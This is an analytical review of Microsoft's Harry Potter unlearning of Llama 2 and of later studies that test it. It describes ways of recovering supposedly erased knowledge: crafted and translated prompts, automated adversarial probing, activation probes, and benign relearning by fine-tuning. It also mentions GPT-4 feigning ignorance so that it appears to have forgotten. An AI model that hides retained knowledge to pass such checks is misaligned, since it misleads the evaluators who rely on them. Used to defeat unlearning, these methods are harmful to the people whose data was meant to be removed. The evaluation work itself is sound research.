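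Other tests of the model produced similar mixtures. The "Harry Hex" series that Eldan and Russinovich found in its list of fictional schools was attributed to Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier and larger test that used 103 questions selected from 1,000 and sampled 20 answers to each. In one answer, the model correctly stated that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors but placed it in a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. Unlike Shostack's questions, these mentioned Harry Potter.

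WHP's labeling method may explain why the model named the wrong authors. The unlearn target included synthetic discussions of the books, some of which probably named Rowling. Once the program had replaced the distinctive names, such a passage would seem to be about an unfamiliar fantasy series, and the baseline model might well predict a different fantasy author. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to name that author after the original title.

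A forum post called *Who is Harry Potter?* had predicted something similar before its author ran any tests. It argued that the altered text would read like a knock-off of Harry Potter, which would leak information about the original into the unlearned model. "Harry Harris" does look like a knock-off. Eldan and Russinovich's explanation, that Llama 2 makes up answers about things it doesn't know, doesn't account for why the made-up answer resembles the original.

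"Voldemar" is two letter changes away from "Voldemort", and Shostack's web searches for "voldemar grunther" found nothing. Since the prompt gave no hint of the name, coincidence is unlikely. The model may have begun to write "Voldemort", which takes several tokens, and then switched to a different ending.

The rest of that answer is weaker evidence. Shostack thinks the description matches many elements of the books, but anyone would infer a feared and mysterious figure from the phrase itself. The explicit answer about the same phrase offers even less evidence beyond listing Harry Potter first. In five of its eight entries, the character seeks "ultimate power over the world", so that detail isn't evidence that the model remembered Voldemort in particular.

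Shostack counted no recoveries from his three prompts about "mudblood", but Eldan and Russinovich's model had produced the word when they gave it the definition. Their prompt also mentioned "the wizarding world", which may have supplied the context that Shostack's prompts lacked. A word can therefore appear forgotten in one test even though a different prompt would recover it.

The plain descriptions did no better. In *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack calls them "too generic". Eldan and Russinovich had already used a fuller version of one, about a boy who sleeps in a cupboard beneath the stairs, is mistreated by his relatives and later discovers that he has magical abilities. Shostack's prompt kept only the boy and the stairs. The original Llama 2 might also have answered it with a story about Timmy, but Shostack didn't run that model.

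In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) gave the original Llama 2 7B model about 250 prompts related to the books. Only 32.7% of the answers contained at least one correct reference that the prompt had not supplied, so a single answer without a reference is weak evidence of forgetting.

### The boy who lived, and a man with the same name

After finishing the ten queries, Shostack learned from a colleague that the books call Harry "the boy who lived", not "the boy who survived". When he tried the correct phrase, the model added "in the cupboard" in one response and "in the wall" in another. Harry sleeps in a cupboard in the novels, but Shostack left these responses out of his count because he had no criterion for counting responses that the books had merely influenced.

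These responses also suggest that the model was continuing his sentence instead of answering it. Llama 2's chat version is designed for user messages with special formatting, which the converted copy may have lacked. If so, Shostack was testing the model under conditions somewhat different from those its developers intended.

Another prompt outside the count produced what he calls the clearest mention by far. It described a news article by a British man named Harry Potter who found his life ridiculous because of his name, and asked what the problem was. The model's answer was that he shared his name with Harry "The Boy Who Lived" Potter, from J. K. Rowling's series.

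The answer shows that the model retained knowledge, since the question mentioned neither the epithet nor Rowling. The model could still name the right author, so its earlier answers crediting the books to Pratchett and Michael Scott did not prove that it had lost the fact. But because the prompt contains the target's name, it doesn't test whether an alias can lead the model to the target.

Oddly, this prompt worked even though the model had answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing a British actor. The subject may have made the difference, since a question about an ordinary man with an awkward name is unlike the text the WHP model was trained on. *Who is Harry Potter?* had predicted that the method would fail on text unlike the source, such as computer code for a Harry Potter video game.

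### Whether "muggle" was in the dictionary

Shostack chose "muggle" and "mudblood" as terms the dictionary might lack, but he didn't check. Neither word is among the 11 entries Eldan and Russinovich print. Their paper refers readers to a GitHub repository for technical details without giving an address. When a reader on Hugging Face asked for the link, Eldan and Russinovich replied that they hadn't got around to releasing the code but would send it by email.

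The full dictionary does not seem to be public. An early 2025 archive of Microsoft's Hugging Face repository for the model, *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter*, lists only the weights, settings, tokenizer, licence and a description. A student project, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Ablation for Unlearning*, could not find all 300 test prompts online and generated more than 1,000 new ones. Lynch and colleagues thank Eldan for evaluation prompts, so he evidently shared some of the material privately.

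Without the dictionary, we can't be sure what explains the "muggle" answer. GPT-4 may have overlooked the word, which could have spoiled some of the training labels. Or the word may have been on the list and the link survived anyway, as happened with "Hogwarts". The second explanation seems more likely because the word is common in the novels and clearly specific to them. If so, a longer list would not have prevented the leak.

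### What ten prompts can establish

Eldan and Russinovich write in their abstract that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". If this claim covers all prompts, a single prompt that recovers such content disproves it, and the prompt that produced the "muggle" answer did so. No model could have produced that answer without having learned about the books somewhere, so it doesn't matter here that Shostack never ran the baseline model.

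Shostack calls the claim "overbroad", which is fair, though the body of the paper is more careful than the abstract and reports a few leaks of "wikipedia-level knowledge". Knowing what "muggle" means is also knowledge of that kind. Shostack therefore refuted the claim of complete erasure, but did not show that the model retained anything only a reader of the novels would know.

Nor can his test measure how often the model leaks. Suppose each answer has a probability $p$ of naming Harry Potter, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such answer in $n$ attempts is

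$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300, so a model that rarely leaks will almost certainly fail a large enough test for complete erasure. Estimating $p$ takes many more than ten answers. Even if Shostack had drawn his prompts at random, two mentions in ten would be compatible with any rate from about 3% to 56%, at the 95% confidence level.

He had chosen prompts that he hoped would work. To and Le made their own WHP version of Llama 2 7B, and it leaked on none of their roughly 250 plain prompts. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of two or more leaks in ten answers would be about 0.4%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. It could come from the prompts, the scoring, or To and Le having trained a new model, so a leak rate means little without these details.

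The conversion is another uncertainty. Converted copies often store the weights with less precision to save memory, and Shostack doesn't give the precision of his. WHP changes the weights only slightly, so coarse rounding might undo some of the unlearning. But *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* reports the same mixture of correct facts and invented series, so the conversion probably didn't cause the pattern.

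Shostack also asked GPT-4, which had not unlearned anything, to act like a model trained to forget Harry Potter. When he mentioned "he who shall not be named", GPT-4 replied that it couldn't discuss the character from the Harry Potter series, which showed that it recognized the reference. He then told it not to refer to the books or to its supposed training, and it answered that the phrase could mean many things. This second answer would pass as forgetting, although the model still had the information about Voldemort. Failed attempts at recovery are therefore much weaker evidence than successful ones.

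### Choosing prompts without knowing the method

When he chose his prompts, Shostack had read only Eldan and Russinovich's blog post, which mentions replacing unique phrases but doesn't list them. He thinks this helped, because if he had studied the paper, he might have assumed that "muggle" was among the thousand or so terms the model had unlearned and not tried it. He calls this anchoring, the tendency to let early information shape later judgements. In his textbook, he had advised developers to explain what they built separately from why they think it is secure, so that the security argument doesn't discourage reviewers from looking for flaws.

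The argument is plausible, but by not reading the paper he missed the prompt that had already recovered "Mudblood", as well as outputs from the original Llama 2 that he could have used for comparison. The forum post's author instead used the description of the method to work out where it should fail. A thorough evaluation could use both kinds of tester.

Shostack also raises the harder problem of testing whether a model has forgotten a real person. A model seems clearly to have failed if it returns the person's name with a fact about them. Russinovich is known for discovering hidden software on Sony music CDs, and he co-wrote the book *Windows Internals*. Shostack asks how to judge a model that mentions the book when prompted about the discoverer of the Sony software. That answer would connect two facts about Russinovich, though it might not name him.

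Testers can write such questions about a well-known person from public sources. Shostack expects that it will be hard to turn the questions into a formal test and to extend that test to members of the general public. A tester would first need to know which facts could identify a private person, and collecting those facts could intrude on the privacy the unlearning was meant to protect.

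## Trivia questions, translations and larger models

Shostack's ten answers were too few to show how much knowledge the released model had kept. In larger tests, other researchers searched the novels for passages that unlearning had barely affected, asked more than a thousand trivia questions, translated prompts into Spanish and Russian, and applied WHP to bigger models. Most of their prompts named Harry Potter or another major character, so they mainly tested whether WHP had broken the links between names on its list and the rest of the books. Only the Russian questions tested a name that the list almost certainly lacked.

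### Searching for passages that WHP barely changed

The first of these tests appeared in October 2023, the month in which Microsoft released the model. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* introduced a measure called Min-K% Prob, designed to tell whether a model saw a given text in training. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a familiar one contains fewer. The measure therefore ignores most of the text and averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens:

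$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$S$ is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and $E$ is the number of tokens in $S$. The researchers set k to 20, so for a sentence of ten tokens they would average over the two least probable.

The researchers cut the first four Harry Potter novels into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words and scored each chunk with both the original Llama 2 and the WHP model. If the two scores differed by less than about 15%, they marked the chunk as suspicious, since unlearning had hardly changed how the model handled it. They gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each of the 188 suspicious chunks and sampled 20 continuations. For 10 of the chunks, GPT-4 rated the similarity to the real text at 4 or more out of 5.

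This is weak evidence, because 200 words reveal a lot about a scene. With 20 attempts, a model that had never read the novels might also occasionally come close to the real continuation, and the researchers did not test such a model.

Their trivia questions are more convincing evidence. The researchers had used the same comparison of scores to select 103 questions, including the one that produced the "Alohomora" answer, from a larger set. The model's answers to these contained 23% of the words in the reference answers on average, compared with 10% for the other questions, so the comparison did find weak spots. The model correctly named the curse that causes unbearable pain as "Crucio" and Hagrid's giant spider as "Aragog", a name it could hardly have guessed. It also knew that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, though it assigned the bank to a "Harry Roper" series by T. L. Knighton.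 These questions began with "In Harry Potter", so a gap in the dictionary cannot explain why the model answered them. But the researchers had picked questions on which they expected WHP to fail, so the answers don't show how often it fails in general.

### Eight tests of the released model

Lynch and colleagues ran a broader evaluation in early 2024. They measured Familiarity under several conditions and used trivia questions to look for knowledge that Familiarity might miss.

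| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell sharply for both models, and WHP stayed below the original |
| Prompts urging the model to remember | WHP's Familiarity rose modestly |
| A summary or the opening lines of the first book added to the prompt | WHP's Familiarity rose |
| Further training on excerpts | With 8,000 sentences, WHP came close to the original's usual score |
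| Trivia questions | WHP beat the original on short answers and came close to it on two-choice questions |
| Reading answers from the network's internal signals | No difference on easy questions, a small one on hard questions |
| An instruction to feign ignorance | The original's Familiarity fell, but not to WHP's level |
| Related subjects | WHP's Familiarity was lower in four out of five |

On the plain prompts, the WHP model had a Familiarity of about 0.09, 77% below the original model's. It also scored below the original in every variant of the test, so the unlearning extended beyond the exact conditions that Eldan and Russinovich used.

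Two simple prompts urged the model to remember. One said that the model knew everything about Harry Potter. In the other, a user said that their grandmother used to read the books aloud and that they were starting to forget the details. Neither prompt contained any facts about the story, so whatever the model added came from its weights.

The gain from summaries is harder to interpret because the longer summary mentions Ron, Hermione, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Muggles. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of it, and Familiarity counts only references that are missing from the prompt. But if the grader saw the original test sentence without the summary, the model could have earned points by copying a name from the summary.

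### Why the drop was 77% in one paper and 98% in another

Eldan and Russinovich had reported a fall from 0.290 to 0.007, or about 98%, for what should have been the same model. Lynch and colleagues' 77% fall to 0.09 implies a score of about 0.39 for the original, so both of their scores were higher than Eldan and Russinovich's. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible explanation from Phillip Guo, one of Lynch's co-authors, that the two teams used slightly different versions of GPT-4 as the grader.

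A more generous grader could easily produce this difference, because false credit makes up a much larger share of a low score than of a high one. If the newer grader wrongly added a hypothetical 0.08 to every model's score, the true scores would be 0.31 and 0.01, a fall of 97%.

There is some evidence that graders make such mistakes. To and Le tested WHP's grading instructions on 50 questions and answers, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the grader. Only 28% of its flags were correct, even when they counted only the highest grade. Eldan and Russinovich's check by hand may have removed some of these errors from their figure.

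Lynch and colleagues also give the divisor that Eldan and Russinovich left out. Their formula in effect divides by the highest possible total, so in 300 completions a score of 0.09 would mean about 27 explicit references, and a score of 0.007 would mean about two.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured Familiarity scores of 0.533 for Llama 2 and 0.044 for WHP, a fall of 92%. All three papers found a large drop in Familiarity, but their scores for the original model range from 0.29 to 0.53, so comparing scores across papers makes little sense.

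### Answers that need no distinctive words

Lynch and colleagues' main objection is that Familiarity depends on the words WHP trains a model to avoid. A model could therefore retain knowledge of the story, leave out the names and score close to zero.

One of their examples shows that the score may miss much of what a model knows. In the prompt, Ron and Hermione are practising spells when one of Ron's goes wrong. The original Llama 2, which knows the books well, continued the story with Hermione shrinking. This continuation adds no references beyond those in the prompt, so it should score zero, just like the WHP model's continuation about a portal in the living room.

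Thaker and colleagues told several models to answer as if they had never known about the series. This halved the Familiarity of Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 scored lower than even the fully unlearned WHP model because it refused to answer. As in Shostack's similar experiment with GPT-4, the instruction kept the knowledge out of the model's answers but did not remove it from the model.

Lynch and colleagues also tested knowledge with 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4. In the two-choice version, the model replied "A" or "B". The wrong answer was either easy to reject or, in the hard set, a plausible one from the world of the books. In the short-answer version, the model replied in its own words and GPT-4 judged whether it was right. The two models had differed widely on Familiarity, but they scored nearly the same on the two-choice questions, and WHP scored slightly higher on the short answers.

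WHP has no obvious way to add new facts about Harry Potter to a model, so its lead probably comes from chance or from differences in how the models phrase their answers. With this many questions, two models with the same underlying accuracy could differ by three or four percentage points by chance.

Lynch and colleagues suggest that WHP did well on the two-choice questions partly because the letters "A" and "B" are not Harry Potter vocabulary. This can't explain the short answers, because a model asked for the name of Harry's owl has to write "Hedwig", the kind of word WHP should suppress. They also suggest that a trivia question, like the request for fictional schools that brought out "Hogwarts", is unlike the passages in WHP's training text. This explanation fits better but is still incomplete, since the model did fail when Eldan and Russinovich asked it who Harry Potter is.

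The trivia test had no baseline model that had not been trained on the books. Such a model would get about half of the two-choice questions right by guessing, and probably more of the easy ones. Where the original Llama 2 does little better than that, equal scores show only that both models are guessing. The short answers are stronger evidence because guessing rarely produces a specific name, such as that of an owl.

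### Reading answers from inside the network

The same two-choice questions served for a test that did not depend on the model's output. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Lynch and colleagues trained a linear probe on these, which is a simple formula that tries to predict the correct answer from the activations $h$ at the last token of the question:

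$$p(\text{A is correct}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the model. If a formula this simple can find the right answer, the activations must contain something that separates right answers from wrong ones.

On the easy questions, probes worked as well on the WHP model as on the original, and they were more accurate than the original model's replies. On the hard questions, the probes on WHP were somewhat less accurate, but still more accurate than the original model's replies.

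The researchers trained a second kind of probe without the correct answers, searching for a direction in the activations along which a question's two options took opposite values. They used the correct answers only to decide which end of that direction meant "right". On the easy questions, this probe also worked about equally well for both models, although it failed at some layers for WHP. On the hard questions, its results were unclear for both.

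Lynch and colleagues conclude that WHP represents knowledge of the books about as well as the original model does. The equal scores on easy questions are limited evidence for this, because a probe could use general knowledge to reject a wrong option that obviously has nothing to do with Harry Potter, perhaps even in a model that had never seen the novels. The hard questions require more knowledge of the books, and WHP scored slightly lower on them. The small drop suggests that the unlearning changed the model's output much more than its internal representation of the answers.

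### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Eldan and Russinovich had checked for side effects with general tests of reasoning and common sense. Lynch and colleagues tested subjects closer to Harry Potter. They wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five subjects, which were English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films, and adapted Familiarity to count references to each subject. The WHP model scored lower than the original on four of the five, and Lynch and colleagues single out English mythology and the films.

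Losing knowledge of the films counts as a side effect only if the unlearn target is the novels rather than everything about Harry Potter. Losing knowledge of English mythology is more clearly a side effect, because people who ask a model to forget a novel don't expect it to forget Merlin.

The reinforced model may be responsible, because WHP will lower the logits of ordinary fantasy words such as "magic". The unlearned model could then be less likely to use those words in other stories about wizards and enchanted swords, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

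The finding has the same weakness as the original Familiarity score. If the WHP model knows more about Harry Potter than its completions show, the same may be true of mythology. Trivia questions on the five subjects could have settled this. The prompt sets are also small, so adding or removing one explicit reference changes a score by about 0.02.

### Questions in Russian

Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the Familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian. WHP again scored below the original Llama 2, which they took as a sign that the unlearning carried over to other languages. They cautioned that the original model did so badly on the translated prompts that there was little knowledge for unlearning to remove.

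Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. When they asked the unlearned model in Russian who Harry Potter was, it correctly replied that he was a fictional character from the novels of J. K. Rowling. Eldan and Russinovich's model had described a British actor when asked the same question in English. In Russian, it also identified Dumbledore and said that Snape teaches magic at a school, although both questions mentioned the Harry Potter books. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that Lynch and colleagues "make the same observation", but that is not what the earlier paper reports.

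Both sets of results can be right. Lynch and colleagues counted distinctive references and averaged over a large set of story prompts, while Schwarzschild and colleagues print three answers to direct questions about basic facts. A model can answer "Who is Harry Potter?" in Russian and still use fewer names from the books in Russian stories than the original model would. The English trivia results show a similar difference between answering questions and continuing stories.

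The two languages also differ in how they write the names. A Spanish prompt normally keeps "Harry Potter", so it still contains terms from WHP's dictionary. Russian spells the name in Cyrillic, "Гарри Поттер", which shares no tokens with the English version. A dictionary drawn from the English novels would not list this spelling, and prompts using it drew out knowledge that prompts using the listed name no longer did. The test had only three questions, but it is the most direct test of an alias among these experiments.

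Later figures strengthen the case that unlearning carries over to Spanish. With Spanish prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues measured a Familiarity of 0.683 for the original Llama 2, higher than its 0.533 in English, and only 0.040 for WHP. The original's high score left room for a large drop. Oddly, two papers with several researchers in common disagree about how well Llama 2 handles Spanish, which is another reason not to rely on exact Familiarity scores.

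### Correct answers that stayed more likely than wrong ones

Schwarzschild and colleagues also used the model's loss to compare the probabilities of true and false answers to questions about Harry Potter. After unlearning, fewer of the true answers had a very low loss, so WHP had an effect. But as a group the true answers remained clearly more likely than the false ones.

They checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of seeing such a large difference if both groups of losses came from the same distribution. This probability was about $10^{-23}$ before unlearning and $6 \times 10^{-14}$ afterwards. The increase suggests that the groups had moved closer together, but chance still can't explain the difference. General plausibility might explain part of it, since some false answers may get a low probability even from a model that was never trained on the books.

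In another test, they searched automatically for prompts that would push the model into answering, without using any information about the correct answer. These prompts drew out 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. Since so many answers could still be recovered, WHP can have removed little of the knowledge behind them.

A sceptic might object that a prompt produced by such a search could contain the answer in disguise. The paper's main idea, the adversarial compression ratio, deals with this by limiting the length of the prompt:

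$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in the target text}}{\text{number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model produced more text than the prompt contained, and Schwarzschild and colleagues count that text as memorised. They tested this standard on other models, using random strings and news articles published after those models were trained, and the search never found a prompt shorter than the text. By the same standard, the unlearned Llama 2 still held nearly as much Harry Potter text as before.

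Their printed example is weaker evidence. Given a short, half-garbled prompt that included "Harry Potter quoted", the model produced Dumbledore's remark that our choices show what we truly are. This is one of the best-known lines in the series, and the model could have learned it from quotation websites. The prompt also named Harry Potter directly, so the model did not produce the line in response to an alias.

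### WHP on larger and newer models

These results all concern one 7-billion-parameter model. To and Le applied WHP to four models, using training data like Eldan and Russinovich's, and measured how often each model leaked on their roughly 250 plain prompts. They then repeated the test with automated probing, in which a program adds a string of tokens to each prompt and keeps adjusting the string to steer the model towards talking about Harry Potter.

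| Model | Original model, plain prompts | WHP, plain prompts | WHP, after probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

WHP removed every reference from Llama 2 7B's answers to the plain prompts, but even with these prompts, the larger Llama 2 still leaked in about one answer in six, and Llama 3.1 in more than one in five. Compared with the original models, leaks fell by 78% for the larger Llama 2 and 58% for Llama 3.1.

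To and Le attribute the higher leakage to the greater capacity of larger models. But Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly bigger than Llama 2 7B and leaked more than the 13-billion-parameter model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on far more text, which probably mentioned Harry Potter in more contexts. To and Le also used the same learning rate and number of passes for every model. Tuning these settings for each model might have worked better, and without that comparison it is hard to say whether WHP itself works less well on newer models. All four models tested are small by current standards.

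### Whether the probing supplied hints

The leakage rates after probing are much higher, but part of the increase may come from the probing itself. To and Le's program adjusts the added tokens to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. Their example is "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". They instruct the grader to count "Harry Potter" and "J.K. Rowling" as leaks if the prompt did not contain them. A model could therefore count as having leaked just by writing the chosen phrase.

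The added tokens could cause a similar problem. The grader looked for references that were not in the original prompt, so it could count a word from the books that the program had added and the model had merely repeated.

The results for OPT-2.7B make this concern more serious. The original model gave no correct references, yet its unlearned version leaked in 5.2% of cases after probing. Either OPT contained some information about Harry Potter that plain prompts didn't bring out, or the probing produced some of the leaks. The leak rate for Llama 2 7B was not much higher, at 8.4%.

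At least one of the leaks looks real. The WHP version of Llama 2 7B was given a description of Quidditch to continue, which mentioned that the game involves four balls. When probed, the model called the balls "Quaffles", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the example phrase. The answer had mistakes, since a match has only one Quaffle, but the model is very unlikely to have produced the word by chance.

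Probing a model that was never trained on the novels would have shown how many leaks the probing itself creates. To and Le had such a model, ICLM-7B, but report no leakage rate for it. Instead, they measured how closely each model's behaviour on the text of the books matched that of ICLM-7B. WHP reduced the gap from 1.28 to 0.45 for OPT-2.7B, but increased it from 0.77 to 1.29 for Llama 2 7B. By this measure, unlearning made Llama 2 7B less like a model that had not been trained on the books, even though the model stopped naming Harry Potter on plain prompts. The comparison is rough because ICLM-7B also differs from Llama 2 in the rest of its training.

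To and Le also didn't report probing results for the original models. For Llama 3.1, the 67.3% after probing is higher than the original model's 54.6% on plain prompts, but this doesn't mean that WHP increased its knowledge, because the original might have leaked even more if probed.

### Training against recovery

Lynch and his four co-authors also worked with Sheshadri and others on a possible remedy, latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT disturbs a model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Ordinary fine-tuning may leave the knowledge in place and only block the usual routes to it. Training that keeps opening new routes may remove more of the knowledge.

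Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns a text $x$ into activations, and $g$ the part that turns activations into predictions. Each round has two steps. First, an algorithm looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the original Harry Potter text $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

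The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The second step leaves $\delta$ in place and adjusts the model's weights to make the generic version of the text more likely and the original less likely.

WHP as Eldan and Russinovich described it has no loss term that directly pushes the model away from the original text. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added one, called the modified version WHP-C, and compared it with and without LAT. The table gives the Familiarity scores under four kinds of prompts. Lower scores mean better unlearning. The last row gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

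| Test | Llama 2 | WHP | WHP-C | WHP-C with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish prompts | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| The grandmother prompt | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| A long summary in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Opening lines of the first book in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

LAT gave the lowest Familiarity in every case. Pushing the model away from the original text was not enough to achieve this, since WHP-C leaked more than plain WHP when the prompt contained a summary. But LAT also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.8 percentage points from the original Llama 2, compared with 0.4 for WHP. Because guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, the 2.8-point drop is about an eighth of the original model's margin over guessing.

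LAT's advantage over plain WHP also depends on how the algorithm chooses and limits the disturbance. In a variant that changed both, LAT still did better on Spanish and on the grandmother prompt, but did worse with a summary (0.119 against 0.085) and with the opening lines (0.083 against 0.062).

Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support but do not confirm the idea that LAT removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. Their Harry Potter experiments could hardly have confirmed it, because they measured forgetting only with Familiarity. The released WHP model also scored low on Familiarity, yet it answered trivia questions as well as the original model. Nobody has reported whether the model trained with LAT can still answer such questions.

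## Recovering "Hermione Granger" from text that never names her

Shostack and most later researchers put questions to the WHP model without changing its weights. In relearning, researchers change the weights by training the unlearned model briefly on new text, then repeat the questions. If the model gives an answer that the new text could not have taught it, the answer must have stayed in its weights. Hu and colleagues used this method to recover the name "Hermione Granger" by training the model on Harry Potter excerpts that never mention her.

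Anyone who can download an unlearned model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download. Hu and colleagues assume the attacker has neither the original model nor all of the forgotten text. They call the attack benign relearning because the new text is harmless in itself, so a user could also trigger it by accident.

### Keeping the answer out of the relearning text

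Lynch and colleagues had already trained the WHP model on Harry Potter excerpts and seen its Familiarity recover. Hu and colleagues object that these excerpts, from the first three novels, directly answer some of the test prompts. Even if the model had forgotten who Harry's friends are, it may be able to name Ron and Hermione after this training because it has learned the answer again.

To rule this out, Hu and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B on the novels, trivia questions and fan discussions, so that it knew the material well. They then used WHP's method to make generic labels for the same text and trained the model on those. For relearning, they took one of the novels and removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The remaining text still mentioned Harry, Ron and Hogwarts, but a reader could not have worked out their friend's name from it.

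GPT-4 wrote ten test questions to which the answer is Hermione Granger. All of them describe her without naming her, for instance as the student with a Time-Turner, a device for travelling back in time. One says only that the character is good at spells and often saves the day, with no word peculiar to the books. Another asks which character in the Harry Potter series stands up for the rights of house-elves and acts to free them from unjust treatment at Hogwarts. The model gave these answers to it:

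| Stage | Answer |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Hermione Granger |
| After unlearning | Emily |
| After 400 steps of relearning | Hermione Granger |

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with up to 1,200 steps of unlearning and up to 1,600 of relearning. The model produced Hermione's name in more than 70% of cases when unlearning was shallow, and less often when it was deeper. They don't say how many steps count as shallow, or whether the longer runs reduced the model's general ability further.

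More relearning did not always help. After 1,600 steps, the model answered the house-elf question with "Dolores Umbridge", a cruel official in the novels. Training for so long on text full of other characters probably made the model more likely to output their names.

### Whether the model remembered or guessed

The strictest check would be to give the same relearning text to a model that had never known the answer. Hu and colleagues did this in a parallel experiment with TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The relearning text mentioned one book by each author, and the questions asked for the others. After 30 steps of relearning, an unlearned Phi-1.5 named a missing title in 40% of cases, while a copy of Phi-1.5 trained only on the relearning text never did.

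They report no such check for Hermione. Ordinary Llama 2 could not have served as the control, because it had already learned who she was. But the check matters less here, since a model is very unlikely to produce "Hermione Granger" by chance.

A bigger weakness is that all ten questions have the same answer. A model that said "Hermione Granger" whenever someone asked about a clever witch would get every question right. The experiment therefore shows that the name was still in the weights, but it is weaker evidence that the model still connected her with house-elves or the Time-Turner. Some questions about other characters would have helped settle this.

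In a variant, Hu and colleagues deleted only the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" from the relearning text, leaving "Granger" and "Weasley". They prompted both the unlearned and relearned models with a summary of the series ending in "Harry Potter's friends are". The unlearned model invented a talented student called Sarah and a warrior called Tomas. The relearned model named Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley. This is a single example, but the pairings of first names and surnames could not have come from the relearning text.

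Hu and colleagues list settings for this test that use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. In their experiments on hazardous biology, they found LoRA unlearning especially easy to reverse. The 70% may therefore overstate how easily someone could undo a version of WHP that changed all the weights.

### Anthony and Mark

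Hu and colleagues suspect that relearning works because unlearning leaves the associations between words in place. Most methods calculate a loss for each token of the unwanted text, given the tokens before it, and take the average:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \frac{\ell_2 + \ell_3 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss for token $i$, which each method defines differently. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. Training makes each token less likely at its position, but if the model later recovers the beginning of a passage, it may recover the rest too. WHP also sets its labels one position at a time, so it could have the same weakness.

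They tested the idea on lists of common English first names:

1. They trained Llama 2 7B on the lists until it could recite them. In some lists, the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times.
2. They made the model unlearn a set of male names that included the pair, until it never produced "Anthony Mark".
3. They cut each unlearned list off after "Anthony" and trained the model briefly on what was left. "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in this text.
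4. They gave the model 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it added "Mark".

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once in the original training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

As "Anthony" became more likely during relearning, "Mark" did too, although nothing in the training text rewarded it. A copy of Llama 2 trained only on the shortened lists never completed the pair, so the link must have survived from the first round of training.

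The Harry Potter novels put Harry, Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts together far more than seven times. If the experiment's result carries over to the novels, recovering any one of these terms could help recover the others. A complete dictionary would not prevent this, because it lists terms one by one and does not remove the connections between them. By the same reasoning, a fact that appears only once beside a person's name should be harder to recover. The number seven depends on how much else the model trained on and for how long.

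### Sentences copied from the fifth novel

The abstract of the same paper describes a different Harry Potter result, in which training on general information about the series made a model recite passages from the books. In this experiment, which did not use WHP's labels, Hu and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 to memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used gradient ascent and similar methods to make it unlearn them. They then trained it on about 1,000 words of facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. GPT-4 wrote this text, which contained no sentence from the excerpt.

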